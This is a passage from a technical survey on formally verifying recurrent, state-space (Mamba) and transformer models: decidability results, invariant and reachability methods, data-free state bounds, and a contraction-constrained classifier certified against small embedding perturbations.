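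A limit on length also makes satisfiability decidable, since only finitely many sequences remain. The difficulty depends on the notation used for the limit. In unary, a limit of 1,000 takes 1,000 strokes, so the input is at least as long as any permitted sequence. The problem is then NP-complete: a proposed sequence is quick to check, but no known method always finds one quickly. In binary, the same limit takes only 10 digits, so the permitted sequences can be exponentially longer than the input, and the problem is at least as hard as any in PSPACE.

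### Transformers under the same restrictions

Constant state size does not seem to be what makes verification decidable, because verification in fixed-width arithmetic is also decidable for transformer encoders, which read a whole text and classify it instead of generating more. *Transformer Encoder Satisfiability* (Sälzer, Alsmann and Lange, 2024) studied these encoders, and its results are very similar to those for fixed-state models. In the table, NEXPTIME is like NP but allows proposed answers of exponential length, and it contains PSPACE.

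| Restriction | Diagonal state-space model | Transformer encoder |
|---|---|---|
| None | undecidable | undecidable |
| Bits grow with the logarithm of the length | undecidable | undecidable |
| Length limit in unary | NP-complete | NP-complete |
| Length limit in binary | PSPACE-hard, in NEXPTIME | NEXPTIME-complete |
| Constant number of bits | PSPACE-complete | decidable, in NEXPTIME if position codes repeat |

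The undecidability proof for encoders uses hardmax, a form of attention that gives all the weight to the highest-scoring positions. Sälzer and colleagues leave open whether the result also holds for the softmax attention that most models use.

Fixed-width arithmetic makes the problem decidable for encoders even though their record of the text grows with every token. With a limited number of bits, attention can distinguish only a limited number of cases, so a very long accepted text must contain a stretch that one can remove without changing the result. The length of that stretch must be a multiple of the period of the position codes, the numbers that mark each token's position, so that later tokens keep their codes. This is again a pigeonhole argument, but it needs specific facts about attention and position codes, whereas the argument for fixed-state models needs only a count of the states.

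Li and Cotterell (2025), in *Characterizing the Expressivity of Transformer Language Models*, show that a transformer with softmax attention over earlier tokens, fixed precision and no position codes can recognise exactly the patterns that a partially ordered finite automaton can. Such an automaton never returns to a state it has left. The transformer can tell which token came first, for example, but not in general which came last. When its attention spreads over many tokens, the individual weights round to zero, so only a bounded number of tokens can have any weight at once.

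Li and Cotterell trained transformers on strings of up to 40 symbols and tested them on strings of 41 to 500. Each language in the predicted class had at least one run that reached 100% accuracy, and no run reached 100% on a language outside the class. On parity, the task of deciding whether a symbol occurs an even number of times, the best run scored 52.1%, barely above chance.

For reading a given text, then, limited precision makes the problem decidable in both architectures, and it can do so even when the state size is not constant. A constant state size without limited precision does not make the problem decidable.

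Constant state size can still reduce the computation needed. *Transformers are Inherently Succinct* (Bergsträßer, Cotterell and Lin, 2025) studies transformers in which each attention operation selects a single position. Deciding whether such a transformer accepts any text is EXPSPACE-complete, so it requires exponential memory in the worst case. The length of the shortest text it accepts can be doubly exponential in the transformer's size. For comparison, 2^10 is about a thousand, while 2^(2^10) has 309 digits. The problem is harder than the NEXPTIME bound for encoders would suggest because attention in these transformers can also use the order of tokens, by looking only at earlier or later ones and by choosing the leftmost or rightmost of several equal matches.

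Part of this advantage disappears when the two architectures recognize the same language. Bergsträßer and colleagues also prove that for some languages, the smallest recurrent network or state-space model is exponentially larger than the smallest transformer. For those languages, verifying a fixed-state model would be an easier type of problem, but the model to verify would be much larger.

### From reading text to writing it

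The satisfiability theorems concern an open loop, in which the tokens come from outside and can be anything. Generation is a closed loop, in which the model's outputs become its inputs. If no text can lead the model to choose a forbidden token next, then its own text cannot either, so a proof for the open loop also holds for the closed loop. The reverse is not true, since the fixed-state toy model from the previous section never emits b after the prompt "b a" but would emit b if someone fed it another b.

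In exact arithmetic the closed loop is no easier, and two-counter machines show this more directly than before. The state holds the two counters, and the output network chooses the next token according to the machine's rules. Greedy decoding then writes out the machine's run with no invalid steps, so the checking layers are unnecessary. Deciding whether the token for the final state ever appears means solving the halting problem for two-counter machines, which Minsky proved undecidable.

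With fixed-width arithmetic the finite-state argument carries over to the closed loop and to any property that a monitor can check. Take the rule that a quotation must end before another begins. A monitor for it needs three states, for text outside a quotation, text inside one and a broken rule, and it stays in the third state once it gets there. The verifier treats the model's memory, the latest token and the monitor's state as one combined state. If the monitor has m states and the vocabulary has |V| tokens, there are at most

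N = 2^(Ldb) · |V| · m

combined states. For a model with a short convolution, Ldb has to include the bits that the convolution stores as well.

Under greedy decoding each combined state has one successor, so a run repeats a state within N steps and then cycles forever. If the monitor has not reached its bad state by then, it never will. Whether the text ever ends is decidable for the same reason, since a run that repeats a state without having produced the end-of-text marker will never produce it. Under a sampler with a cut-off, any reachable bad state can be reached in fewer than N steps. To cover every prompt, the search first guesses the prompt token by token and then switches to tokens that the decoding rule allows. All these searches need only polynomial memory in the size of the model and the monitor.

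The monitor runs alongside the model, so it can check properties that the model could not track itself. *Words and Temporal Graphs* (Alsmann, Noori and Lange) explains that diagonal models with fixed precision cannot recognise every pattern that a finite automaton can, but this doesn't restrict which properties of their text a verifier can check.

The argument assumes that the same state and token always lead to the same next state. Floating-point sums depend on the order of addition, and Bergsträßer and colleagues state their results for a fixed order of evaluation. If the hardware changes the order between runs, a state can have several successors even under greedy decoding. A verifier can include all of these successors, and the system remains finite.

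Constant state size matters more in the closed loop than in the open one. A transformer can use the text it generates as working memory, writing intermediate results and reading them back later. According to *Constant Bit-size Transformers Are Turing Complete* (2025), on inputs of length n, transformers with a constant number of bits per value and a window of s(n) tokens can solve exactly the problems a Turing machine can solve with memory proportional to s(n). If the window can grow without limit, fixed precision is not enough to make verification decidable.

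*Position* (2026), a paper on the Turing-completeness of transformers, objects that a window that grows with the input describes a family of models rather than a single model. Deployed transformers have a fixed window, so they are finite-state too, provided that the software managing their context keeps no unbounded record. Li and Cotterell's result covers language models as well as recognisers, so the transformers they describe also remain finite-state when they generate, even with an unlimited cache. A fixed-state model in fixed-width arithmetic is finite-state without such conditions on its window or position codes.

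Premise 2 is therefore true for fixed-state models as computers run them. The guarantee comes from having finitely many states, but there are too many to search in practice. At 16 bits per value, the memory of the smallest Mamba takes about 11 million bits, so N has more than three million digits.

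## Invariant inference and reachability for recurrent networks

A search cannot feasibly visit that many states one at a time. Researchers who verify recurrent networks usually treat the memory as a list of real numbers and describe regions of values with linear inequalities, so one calculation covers infinitely many states. Premise 3 depends on whether such regions can be tight enough to prove anything useful.

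Most of these methods build on verifiers for feed-forward networks, which have no memory. Such a verifier takes a network, an input condition and an output condition, and searches for an input that meets the first and produces an output that meets the second. The output condition usually describes the bad outcome, so the network is safe if no such input exists. The usual activation, ReLU, has two linear pieces (zero for negative inputs, the input itself for positive ones), and the network becomes linear once the verifier has chosen a piece for every neuron. However, k neurons have up to 2^k combinations of pieces. The problem is NP-complete, and known exact methods can take exponential time in the number of neurons.

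### Unrolling

Jacoby and colleagues explain their method with a toy network that has a single memory value m, which starts at 0. At each step the network reads a number x, computes v = max(0, m + x), outputs v and stores it as the new m. The inputs 0.5, 1.5, −1 and −3 give the outputs 0.5, 2, 1 and 0. The goal is to prove that if every input lies between −3 and 3, the output stays below 16 for the first five steps.

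Unrolling makes five copies of the network and uses each copy's output as the next copy's memory. This gives an equivalent feed-forward network, so a complete verifier gives an exact answer. But the unrolled network has five ReLU neurons instead of one, with up to 32 combinations of pieces, and 100 steps would give up to 2^100.

Solvers can skip most combinations, but the time still rises steeply with the number of steps. Hosseini and colleagues measured it on a network that controls a simulated moon lander and has two recurrent layers of 32 units each. RNSVerify, a tool based on unrolling, needed about 23 seconds to check a claim about the lander's angle after one step, about half an hour after four steps and more than two hours after five. At six steps it reached the 10,000-second time limit.

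### Bounding the memory instead of copying it

Jacoby and colleagues avoid the copies by using a bound on the memory. For the toy network, the method works as follows.

1. Replace the memory unit with an ordinary input m, and add an input t for the time step. This gives a feed-forward network for a single step, called the snapshot network, which is only one neuron larger than the original.
2. Propose a bound on m that is a linear function of time, here m ≤ 3(t − 1).
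3. Prove that the bound is inductive. At t = 1 the memory is 0 and so is the bound. For the later steps, ask the verifier for values of x, m and t such that m satisfies the bound but v exceeds 3t, the bound for the next step. There are none, because v is at most 3(t − 1) + 3 = 3t.
4. Use the bound to prove the claim. Ask the verifier for values with t between 1 and 5, m ≤ 3(t − 1) and an output of at least 16. There are none, because the output is at most 12 + 3 = 15.
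5. If either check fails, change the slope of the bound and try again.

Each check concerns one copy of the network, however many steps the claim covers.

The way a check fails determines how to change the slope. The slope is too small if the bound is not inductive, and too large if the bound is inductive but doesn't prove the claim. A binary search over slopes from −100 to 100 tries 0, 50, 25, 12.5, 6.25 and 3.125. The bound with slope 0 is not inductive. The next four bounds are inductive but allow outputs above 16. With a slope of 3.125, the output is at most 4 × 3.125 + 3 = 15.5, which proves the claim.

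A search that ends without a proof does not settle whether the claim is true, because the snapshot network is an over-approximation and also accepts memory values that no run would produce.

Layers with several memory units are harder because each unit can affect all the others, so loosening one bound may invalidate another. Jacoby and colleagues therefore choose all the slopes in a layer together by solving a mixed-integer linear program, an optimisation problem with linear constraints and some variables restricted to whole numbers. The program contains constraints for every step up to a maximum time the user supplies.

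The linear template needs a maximum time for another reason. Jacoby and colleagues give an example in which a second memory unit adds up the outputs of the first. Over the first five steps, the first unit can output up to 3, 6, 9, 12 and 15, so the second can reach 45. The second unit's maximum value grows quadratically, so it eventually exceeds any linear bound.

They bound the second memory by 9(t − 1). This bound is correct for all five steps, but like "x is not 7", it is not inductive, so the one-step check would reject it. At t = 4 it allows a memory of 27, and the first unit can add 12, for a total of 39, which is above the next bound of 36. The smallest slope that passes the check at every step is 12, which allows a final output of 4 × 12 + 15 = 63. That is too loose to prove the example's claim that the output stays below 60.

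A proof about text of any length needs bounds that stop growing. The template α(t − 1) has no constant term, so a slope of zero would force the memory to be exactly 0. It cannot express "between −3 and 3 at every step", although a template with a constant term could.

### Tests on speaker recognition

Jacoby and colleagues tested their program, RnnVerify, on six networks that identify which of 20 people is speaking. Each network has about 220 neurons, with one or two recurrent layers of two to eight memory units followed by five layers without memory. For each network they took 25 inputs of 40 numbers and repeated each input at every step. They asked whether changing any of the numbers by up to 0.01 could raise the runner-up's score to the top speaker's. Doing this for every length from 2 to 20 steps gave 2,850 queries.

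RnnVerify proved 1,919 of the 2,850 queries, or 67%, and was inconclusive on the other 931. The median time was 5.4 seconds and the longest was 95 minutes. The program generally proved fewer claims at greater lengths. For a network with a single layer of eight memory units, it proved all 25 claims at two steps, five at three steps and two at each length from four to 20. Jacoby and colleagues attribute this to the linear bounds, which keep growing with time although the values in the network typically do not. Where the bounds suffice, the method can be very fast. On a smaller network, RnnVerify settled a query over 180 steps in 2.5 seconds, while RNSVerify had not settled it after 24 hours.

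Some of these proofs may be wrong. *Verification of Recurrent Neural Networks with Star Reachability* (Tran, Choi and colleagues, 2023) applied a different method to the same networks. RnnVerify had certified the smaller network for all 25 inputs, but at 20 steps Tran and colleagues constructed inputs that changed the network's answer for 12 of them. A slight difference in the claims the two groups checked may explain part of the conflict. Jacoby and colleagues compared the top speaker only with the runner-up, whereas Tran and colleagues required the top speaker to stay ahead of everyone. But RnnVerify still certified all 25 inputs when Tran and colleagues raised the permitted change to 1, a hundred times the original. This suggests a fault in the program rather than in the method, which a short induction shows to be sound. Such a dispute should be relatively easy to settle when the proof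 uses an invariant, because another verifier can check the final bounds without repeating the search.

### Claims without a time limit

Hosseini and colleagues verify agents that form a closed loop with their environment. They check whether something holds always, eventually or until something else happens. They show that claims about a limited number of steps are decidable, but claims without a time limit are undecidable in general. To prove undecidability, they use an environment that returns the agent's last action as its next observation, so a recurrent network reads its own output, as a text generator does. As in the previous section, the proof relies on such a network's ability to simulate any Turing machine.

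No algorithm can settle every case, so Hosseini and colleagues combine several partial methods. The fastest is bound propagation through time, the range-tracking method whose bounds were too loose for their toy network, where the running value is always 0.

A mixed-integer encoding avoids this loss by keeping the equations for all earlier steps. For each ReLU y = max(0, x), with x between −M and M, a standard encoding adds a variable δ that must be 0 or 1, with four constraints:

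y ≥ 0, y ≥ x, y ≤ Mδ, y ≤ x + M(1 − δ).

If δ is 1, they force y = x, and if δ is 0, y = 0. In the toy example, each step adds max(0, x₂ − x₁) to the running value, subtracts x₁ + x₂ and replaces a negative result with 0. For inputs between 0 and 1, the amount added never exceeds the amount subtracted, so the value stays at 0. The solver can prove this because both amounts depend on the same x₁ and x₂.

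The number of variables grows in proportion to the number of steps, and the solving time can grow exponentially. Bound propagation can also remove some of these variables. If it shows that a ReLU's input is never negative, the ReLU has no effect and needs no δ. On the moon lander at ten steps, the combined method took 396 to 553 seconds, compared with 1,392 to 2,241 for the mixed-integer encoding alone.

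To check claims that something eventually happens, Hosseini and colleagues search for a lasso, a run that revisits a state before the event has happened and so can loop forever without it.

The printed algorithm reports a lasso whenever the set of possible states at one step overlaps the set at an earlier step. An overlap does not prove that there is a lasso if there are several starting states. Suppose a counter starts at 0 or 1 and increases by 1 at each step. Its possible values are {0, 1} at first and {1, 2} one step later. The sets overlap, but no run repeats a value. A correct test must check whether a single run visits the same state twice. Even then, a run in exact arithmetic can approach a loop ever more closely without repeating a state.

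For claims that something always holds, they search for an inductive invariant in two ways. The outward search starts with the initial states and adds the states reachable in one step, two steps and so on, until another step adds nothing new. The inward search starts with the whole state space and repeatedly applies the step to the entire set, so each new set lies inside the previous one. If the set after k steps contains no bad states, every run is safe from step k on, and only the earlier steps remain to be checked.

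For example, let x start at 0 and change to x/2 + 1 at each step, in a state space from 0 to 10. The goal is to prove that x never exceeds 5. The outward search finds 0, 1, 1.5, 1.75 and so on, and never finishes because every step adds a new value. The inward search goes from the interval [0, 10] to [1, 6] and then to [1.5, 4]. So from the second step on, x is at most 4 wherever it started, and the first two values, 0 and 1, are also below 5. The inward search succeeds because the starting point affects x less at each step. The same is true of a state-space layer on fixed inputs when its transition factors stay below some number less than 1.

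Hosseini and colleagues tested the invariant search on a cart that must keep a pole balanced indefinitely. They tried four limits on the pole's angle and allowed at most nine steps of search.

| Recurrent layers | Result |
|---|---|
| One layer of 16 units | violations found within about 3 seconds |
| Two layers of 16 units | proofs for all four limits, in 5 to 12 seconds each |
| One layer of 32 units | a proof in 41 seconds for one limit, no answer in 10,000 seconds for two others |

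These proofs cover unlimited time, a closed loop and a network with memory, which is close to what a guarantee about text requires. However, the cart's motion involves trigonometric functions, which Hosseini and colleagues replaced with piecewise-linear approximations. A proof that uses these approximations applies to the cart only if they enclose its true motion. The networks are also tiny compared with a language model.

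### Pushing sets through the recurrence

Reachability methods compute the set of states that the network can be in after each step. Tran and colleagues represent these sets as star sets. A star set consists of all points

c + α₁v₁ + … + α_m v_m,

where c is a fixed centre, the v's are fixed vectors and the numbers α satisfy a list of linear inequalities. Any bounded convex polyhedron can be written this way. To multiply a star set by a matrix, one multiplies the centre and the vectors and leaves the inequalities alone. To cut it with a plane, one adds an inequality. *NNV*, a tool whose developers described it in *NNV* (2020), uses star sets because these two operations are easier on them than on ordinary polyhedra.

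One step for a recurrent layer has three parts:

1. Multiply the set of old states by the recurrent weights and add the bias.
2. Add the set of possible inputs, multiplied by the input weights. The sum contains every combination of a state and an input.
3. Apply ReLU to one neuron at a time. If a neuron's value can be either positive or negative, cut the set in two and replace the negative values with zero.

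In the toy network of Jacoby and colleagues, m + x ranges from −3 to 3 at the first step. Setting negative values to 0 gives two sets, the interval from 0 to 3 and the single point 0. Both sets split again at the next step, so there are four sets after two steps and up to 32 after five. With n memory units, there can be up to 2^(nT) sets of memory states after T steps.

The actual number depends heavily on the input. On the small speaker-recognition network, some inputs needed only one output set at 20 steps, and the calculation took a few hundredths of a second. For the input with the fastest growth, the number of sets rose from 3 at five steps to 34 at ten, 377 at fifteen and 4,181 at twenty, while the time rose from 0.05 to 378 seconds.

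To avoid splitting, Tran and colleagues can replace the two pieces of a ReLU with the smallest triangle that contains them. For inputs between l and u, with l negative and u positive, the triangle is given by

y ≥ 0, y ≥ x, y ≤ u(x − l)/(u − l).

Each step now has only one set, though its description still gains variables and inequalities. The result is less precise. If the input ranges from −1 to 1, the triangle allows any output up to 0.5 at x = 0, where the true output is 0. In a recurrent network, this error enters the memory and affects the next step. If each step halves the old error and adds a new error e, the total stays below 2e. If each step preserves the old error, the total grows in proportion to the length, and if each step enlarges it, the total grows exponentially.

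Both patterns appear in the tests. For a network with two recurrent layers of two units each, the method proved 23 of the 25 claims at five steps, 21 at ten, 10 at fifteen and 9 at twenty. For a network with one layer of four units, it proved 24 at five steps and all 25 at twenty. Tran and colleagues proved 2,463 of the 2,850 queries overall. They report that RnnVerify proved 2,191, more than the 1,919 that Jacoby and colleagues reported.

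These calculations produce one set for each step up to the last one computed, so a proof for 20 steps doesn't cover step 21. To cover every length, the verifier must also show that a further step adds no new states, as in the outward search. According to Jacoby and colleagues, *Verification of Recurrent Neural Networks for Cognitive Tasks via Reachability Analysis* does this by computing polytopes that are invariants of a network's layers. The paper's networks perform decision-making tasks from neuroscience experiments.

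Closed loops cause a further difficulty, because adding every state to every input is exact only when the inputs come from outside the loop. Suppose the state x lies between 0 and 1, the input u is a copy of x, and the next state is x − u. The next state is always 0, but treating x and u as independent gives a range from −1 to 1. Star sets can avoid this by describing x and u with the same variables α. *NNV* reports that this removes an explosion of error that occurs with polyhedra.

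*Forward and Backward Reachability Analysis of Closed-loop Recurrent Neural Networks* (Zhang and Xu, 2026) computes exact reachable sets for a recurrent network whose output becomes its next input. It uses hybrid zonotopes, which include binary variables that can only be −1 or 1, so a single hybrid zonotope can represent many separate polytopes. Each ReLU whose input can have either sign adds one binary variable, four continuous variables and three equations. If the user limits the number of binary variables, the method applies the triangle relaxation to the remaining ReLUs. The method can also work backwards from a bad region to the starting states that lead there.

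In Zhang and Xu's main test, a recurrent layer of four units imitates the motion of two carts with springs and dampers, and another layer of eight units controls the carts. They computed the sets for five steps, and the number of ReLUs that needed a binary variable rose from three at the second step to nine at the fifth. The method does not unroll the network, but its sets still become more complex as the number of steps grows.

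### What a selective state-space model changes

The linear update of a state-space layer is an advantage for these methods. In the recurrent networks above, each memory unit passes through a ReLU at every step, which causes the splitting. A time-invariant state-space layer has no such activation in its recurrence, so if the inputs come from a star set, the new states form a single star set at any sequence length, with no splitting or approximation error.

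Mamba loses part of this advantage because its transition factor depends on the input, whereas the star-set calculation needs a known matrix. In the first layer, a verifier could consider each possible input separately. Because of the short convolution, each case has to fix the last four tokens, which makes every coefficient in the layer a known number and the update exactly linear. But with a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, there are about 6 × 10^18 cases. In the higher layers, the coefficients also depend on the states of the layers below, so they can vary even when the recent tokens are fixed.

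All the encodings above need piecewise-linear functions or approximations to them. Some parts of Mamba are already piecewise linear, including the matrix multiplications, the weighted sum in the convolution and the comparison of scores in greedy decoding. The operations in the next table are not.

| Operation | Where Mamba uses it | Why the encoding is inexact |
|---|---|---|
| Product of two varying quantities | transition factor times state, input term, output weights times state, gate | the product is a curved surface |
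| Exponential | transition factor exp(Δ_t A) | the curve has no straight pieces |
| Softplus, log(1 + e^x) | timescale Δ_t | also a smooth curve |
| SiLU, x/(1 + e^(−x)) | after the convolution and in the gate | also a smooth curve |
| Normalisation | before each block | it divides by a square root that depends on the whole vector |

Jacoby and colleagues note that their method can handle other functions if piecewise-linear constraints enclose them. For a product w = a · h, with a and h both between 0 and 1, the standard enclosure is

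w ≥ 0, w ≥ a + h − 1, w ≤ a, w ≤ h.

At a = h = 0.5 the true product is 0.25, but the enclosure allows anything from 0 to 0.5. Dividing the ranges into smaller pieces reduces the error but multiplies the number of cases. The smallest Mamba has 589,824 such products per token in its state updates alone.

The exponential presents a similar trade-off. Between −2 and 0, a straight line through the endpoints of the curve is up to 0.21 too high. Using two lines that meet at −1 reduces the largest error to 0.08 but adds a yes-or-no choice for each exponential. For normalisation, the bound of √D on every entry gives a simple enclosure but discards all information specific to the text.

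Errors in the transition factor matter most because they affect the state at every step. The counter with a factor of 0.99 never exceeds 100. An approximation that allows a factor of 0.995 doubles this bound to 200, and one that allows a factor of 1 gives no bound.

Approximating each operation separately also discards the links between them. In Gu and Dao's version of the update, the new state is a weighted average, a · h + (1 − a) · u, where u is the target computed from the input. If u never exceeds 1 and the state starts at or below 1, the state never exceeds 1, whatever the weights. But if a lies between 0.05 and 0.95 and a verifier encodes a and 1 − a as independent numbers in that range, both can be 0.95 at once, and the bound on the state rises from 1 to 0.95/0.05 = 19. A proof designed for Mamba's own equations can keep the link between a and 1 − a, and with it the bound of 1.

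## Bounds that hold at every length in Mamba-type layers

A Mamba layer has an invariant of this kind by construction, so a verifier does not need to search for one. The invariant holds for texts of every length, and its size depends only on the weights. Premise 3 also requires the invariant to be tight enough to prove something useful, which is much harder to achieve.

### The weighted-average invariant

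Mamba's update in Gu and Dao's paper comes from exact discretisation. The model treats the input as constant for a stretch of time Δ_t and solves a simple differential equation over that stretch. For one state entry with decay rate λ (the positive number −A), the result is

h_t = a_t h_{t−1} + (1 − a_t) c_t, where a_t = exp(−λΔ_t) and c_t = B_t u_t / λ.

The target c_t is the value the state would settle at if the input stayed the same. Since a_t lies between 0 and 1, each new state is a weighted average of the old state and the target.

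Suppose no target is larger than M in absolute value. If the old state lies between −M and M, so does the new state, because it is a weighted average of the old state and the target. The state starts at 0, so the interval from −M to M is an inductive invariant. Horbatko (2026) proved this for Mamba in *Sessa* as a step towards comparing how long different architectures retain information. Humphries and Midgley built on the same invariant and checked its proof in Isabelle/HOL.

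The state stays bounded even when the transition factor is arbitrarily close to 1. In an ordinary recurrence h_t = a h_{t−1} + b, the state can climb to b/(1 − a), which grows without limit as a approaches 1. In Mamba's update, the input term shrinks along with 1 − a_t, so a state that decays very slowly also takes in very little new input.

M comes from the weights in four steps.

1. Each block starts with layer normalisation, which also confines an attention cache. If the input vector has d entries, no normalised entry can exceed √(d − 1) before the learned gain and offset.
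2. The block multiplies the normalised vector by a weight matrix. Leaving the gain and offset aside, the largest possible output of a row is √d times the row's length, once its mean has been subtracted. For a row of 64 weights, half of them 0.1 and half −0.1, this gives 8 × 0.8 = 6.4. Bounding each entry separately would give about 51.
3. Interval arithmetic carries these ranges through the convolution, the activation function and the remaining projections. The results are ranges for u_t, B_t and Δ_t.
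4. M is the largest possible |B_t u_t| divided by λ.

This bound is data-free because no step uses any text. Each block has its own normalisation, so the interval for a state entry in the last block is valid whatever the earlier blocks output. In exact arithmetic, no prompt can push a state entry out of its interval.

This precision depends on keeping the link between a_t and 1 − a_t. Humphries and Midgley found that dropping the link made the intervals about 95 times as wide on a small trained model.

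For the released Mamba code, the invariant also requires an upper limit on the timescale Δ_t, because the code simplifies the input term to Δ_t B_t u_t. The new state is still a weighted average, but its target is now c_t multiplied by x/(1 − e^(−x)), where x = λΔ_t. This multiplier grows without limit as x increases, and is 1.05 at x = 0.1 and 3.16 at x = 3. Softplus has no upper limit, but normalisation limits its input, so the weights also determine a limit on Δ_t. The released update therefore has an invariant of the same form, with a wider interval.

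### How far two runs can part

Many robustness questions compare two runs, such as one on a text and one on the same text with slightly altered inputs. The invariant shows only that both states lie between −M and M, so it doesn't rule out a difference of 2M even when the inputs are almost identical. Humphries and Midgley prove a sharper bound that also holds at every length.

Let a_t, c_t and h_t belong to the first run and a′_t, c′_t and h′_t to the second. Subtracting one update from the other gives

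h_t − h′_t = a_t (h_{t−1} − h′_{t−1}) + (1 − a_t)(c_t − c′_t) + (a_t − a′_t)(h′_{t−1} − c′_t).

The first term is what remains of the old gap. The second comes from the difference in targets, and the third from the difference in timescales.

The third term is the troublesome one, since it could add a fixed amount at every step. The proof controls it by comparing the timescales as a ratio. If they differ by at most a factor of e^ρ at every step, then

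|a_t − a′_t| ≤ (e^ρ − 1)(1 − a_t).

Both new contributions now carry the factor 1 − a_t. If the targets never differ by more than η, the gap obeys

gap_t ≤ a_t gap_{t−1} + (1 − a_t) E, with E = η + 2M(e^ρ − 1).

This is again a weighted average, so two runs that start from the same state in the interval never get further apart than E. E is 0.21 when M = 1, the targets are identical, and ρ = 0.1, which allows the timescales to differ by about 10%.

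*A Control-Theoretic View of Mamba on Stability and Robustness* (Cao, Liu and colleagues, 2026) gives the closest earlier bound. They measure the difference between timescales by subtraction, and their bound grows linearly with sequence length. For instance, when λΔ_t is 0.0001, raising it by 0.01 changes the transition factor by about 100 times the weight on the new input, so errors can accumulate faster than the state forgets them. A positive lower limit on the timescale stops this growth, but the bound becomes enormous if the limit is tiny. For one trained model with Mamba's softplus timescale, the lower limit that Humphries and Midgley could guarantee was about 10⁻²¹.

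E cannot be improved much. Suppose two runs have targets that alternate between M and −M, but the first always gives slightly more weight to M and the second slightly more to −M. The first then hovers above zero and the second below it. With M = 1 and ρ = 0.1, such runs can get almost 0.1 apart, about half the theorem's bound. A numerical search found no pair that gets farther apart. A similar theorem holds for the released code, with a larger constant that also depends on the ceiling.

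### Tests on order-book models

Humphries and Midgley tested their bounds on data from a limit order book, the running list of offers to buy and sell a security. Such data arrive continuously, so a model may run far beyond its training lengths. They trained two small models on one day of records for the fund SPY, about 4.55 million rows. Each model uses a window of 100 updates to predict how the price will move over the next 100. Each has two Mamba blocks, with 128 channels per block and 16 state entries per channel. One model keeps its timescales between 0.001 and 0.1, and the other uses softplus for them.

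They computed how much a block can magnify a small change in its normalised input, and compared their theorem's bound with one of the type that Cao and colleagues use.

| Timescale | Block | Bound at every length | Additive bound at 5,000 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Limited | first | 9.3 million | 5.0 billion |
| Limited | second | 6.1 million | 3.3 billion |
| Softplus | first | 18.5 million | 359 billion |
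| Softplus | second | 14.6 million | 287 billion |

The additive bound is tighter only for about the first eight steps with limited timescales, and never with softplus. Even the better bound is very loose, because a magnification of 9.3 million means that a change of one millionth in the input could move the output by up to 9.3.

Gradient attacks estimate how large the effect can be by repeatedly adjusting the input in whatever direction changes the output most. On sequences of 10 to 5,000 steps, the data-free bounds were between 306,000 and 3.23 million times as large as the largest effect the attacks found. The true worst case may be larger than that effect, so these ratios are upper limits on how loose the bounds are.

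They also located the source of the slack by comparing the bound after each stage in the first block of the limited-timescale model with the largest change that random perturbations produced at that stage.

| Stage | Bound divided by largest observed change |
|---|---|
| Scan input u_t | 8.2 |
| B_t | 134 |
| Target c_t | 537 |
| State h_t | 15,400 |
| Weighted sum of state entries | 324,000 |
| Block output | 46.5 million |

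Random perturbations miss the worst case, so these figures overstate the slack too. They still suggest that the recurrence accounts for a modest part of it. Across the four blocks, the recurrence multiplies the ratio by 18 to 39, and the gate and output projection together multiply it by 98 to 147. Length was the main obstacle for RnnVerify's linear bounds, but the bounds here hold at every length. Most of their slack comes from assuming the worst value in every range at once, although no single input produces all those values.

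Bounds around one known input are much tighter. If the verifier follows the actual timescales and states of a given sequence, and changes to the input are no larger than 0.0001, the bound is at most 12.7 times what the attacks find. Such a bound covers small changes to a sequence the model has already processed. A proof about all future text cannot start from a known sequence, so it needs some other way to narrow the ranges.

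### Rounding and stacked blocks

These theorems assume exact arithmetic. A computer adds a small rounding error at every step, and this error does not shrink with 1 − a_t as the input term does, so the cancellation that made a floor unnecessary does not apply to it. If each step adds an error of at most ε, the total can reach ε/(1 − a), where a is the largest transition factor the model can produce.

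With limited timescales, the accumulated rounding error is at most about 1,100 times the error of one step. In 32-bit arithmetic this is roughly 0.0002M, so a slightly wider interval would restore the state bound. Rounding affects the comparison of two runs more. For input changes of one millionth, their combined rounding errors exceed the certified change of state in 49% of the state entries in one block and 61% in the other. With softplus and a guaranteed floor near 10⁻²¹, widening the interval to allow for rounding would be useless.

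A transition factor can also round to exactly 1, which invalidates the proof. In bfloat16, a 16-bit format common in language models, neighbouring numbers just below 1 are about 0.004 apart, so a factor of 0.9991 becomes 1. The update then adds to the state without removing anything. Suppose the target stays at 1, the weight on it is 0.0009, and the computer stores the state more precisely. The state passes 1 after about 1,100 steps and reaches 9 after 10,000, although by the theorem it should always stay below 1. Humphries and Midgley report that the slowest factors of the model with limited timescales round to 1 in bfloat16, and that the slowest factors of the softplus model can do so even in 32-bit arithmetic. A designer could prevent this with a floor high enough for the number format, but the model would then forget faster.

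Their bounds on two runs also cover only a single block. To chain blocks, a verifier must know how much normalisation can magnify a difference between its inputs. On actual data, the factor was at most 3.9. But if all entries of the vector are equal, their standard deviation is zero, so normalisation divides by a tiny safety constant and the factor rises to about 653. A bound that holds for every input has to allow for that case. Multiplying this larger factor by the bounds for the two blocks with limited timescales gives about 4 × 10^16, and the smallest Mamba language model has 24 blocks. The state intervals avoid this problem because each block computes its own from scratch.

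### A contraction condition for fixed matrices

The analysis is simpler for a time-invariant layer, whose transition matrix is the same at every step, and such a layer may be enough for a safety classifier. In *Bounded Reachability & Jailbreak Detection via Contraction-Constrained State Space Models*, Thapliyal (2026) studied a small classifier that labels comments as toxic or harmless. It reads up to 64 words and has eight state entries, which a full matrix A mixes at every step. Thapliyal examined whether an adversary can change the label by shifting every coordinate of every word's embedding, the vector that represents the word, by up to δ.

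The method tracks a lower and an upper bound for each state entry. Let w_t be the list of half-widths of these ranges, |A| the matrix A with all minus signs removed, and b the half-widths that one step's perturbation adds. Then

w_t = |A| w_{t−1} + b.

Thapliyal measures A by its row-sum norm, the largest sum of absolute values in any row. If this norm is below 1 (the contraction condition), each step shrinks the old ranges before adding b, so the widths stay bounded at every length. During training, a penalty pushes the norm down whenever it exceeds 1.

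The penalty lowered the norm from 1.091 to 0.999. The share of correctly classified comments with a certified label rose from 41% to 59% at δ = 0.0001, and from 0.3% to 26% at δ = 0.001. (Another passage of the paper gives 68% instead of the 59% in the results table.) Both values of δ are small, and a typical one-letter typo shifts an embedding by more than 0.0001. The classifier's narrow margins also limit the result. Correctly classified toxic comments score only 0.14 above the decision threshold on average, and at δ = 0.001 the range of possible scores extends 0.11 to 0.18 in each direction for most comments.

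The contraction condition is sufficient but not necessary, although Thapliyal claims it is both. A counterexample is the matrix A with rows (0, 2) and (0, 0), whose row-sum norm is 2. This matrix puts twice the second entry into the first and clears the second, so any perturbation disappears after two steps. If each step adds δ to both half-widths, they are δ and δ after the first step, and 3δ and δ after every later step. The paper's proposition implies that they grow at least as fast as 2^t.

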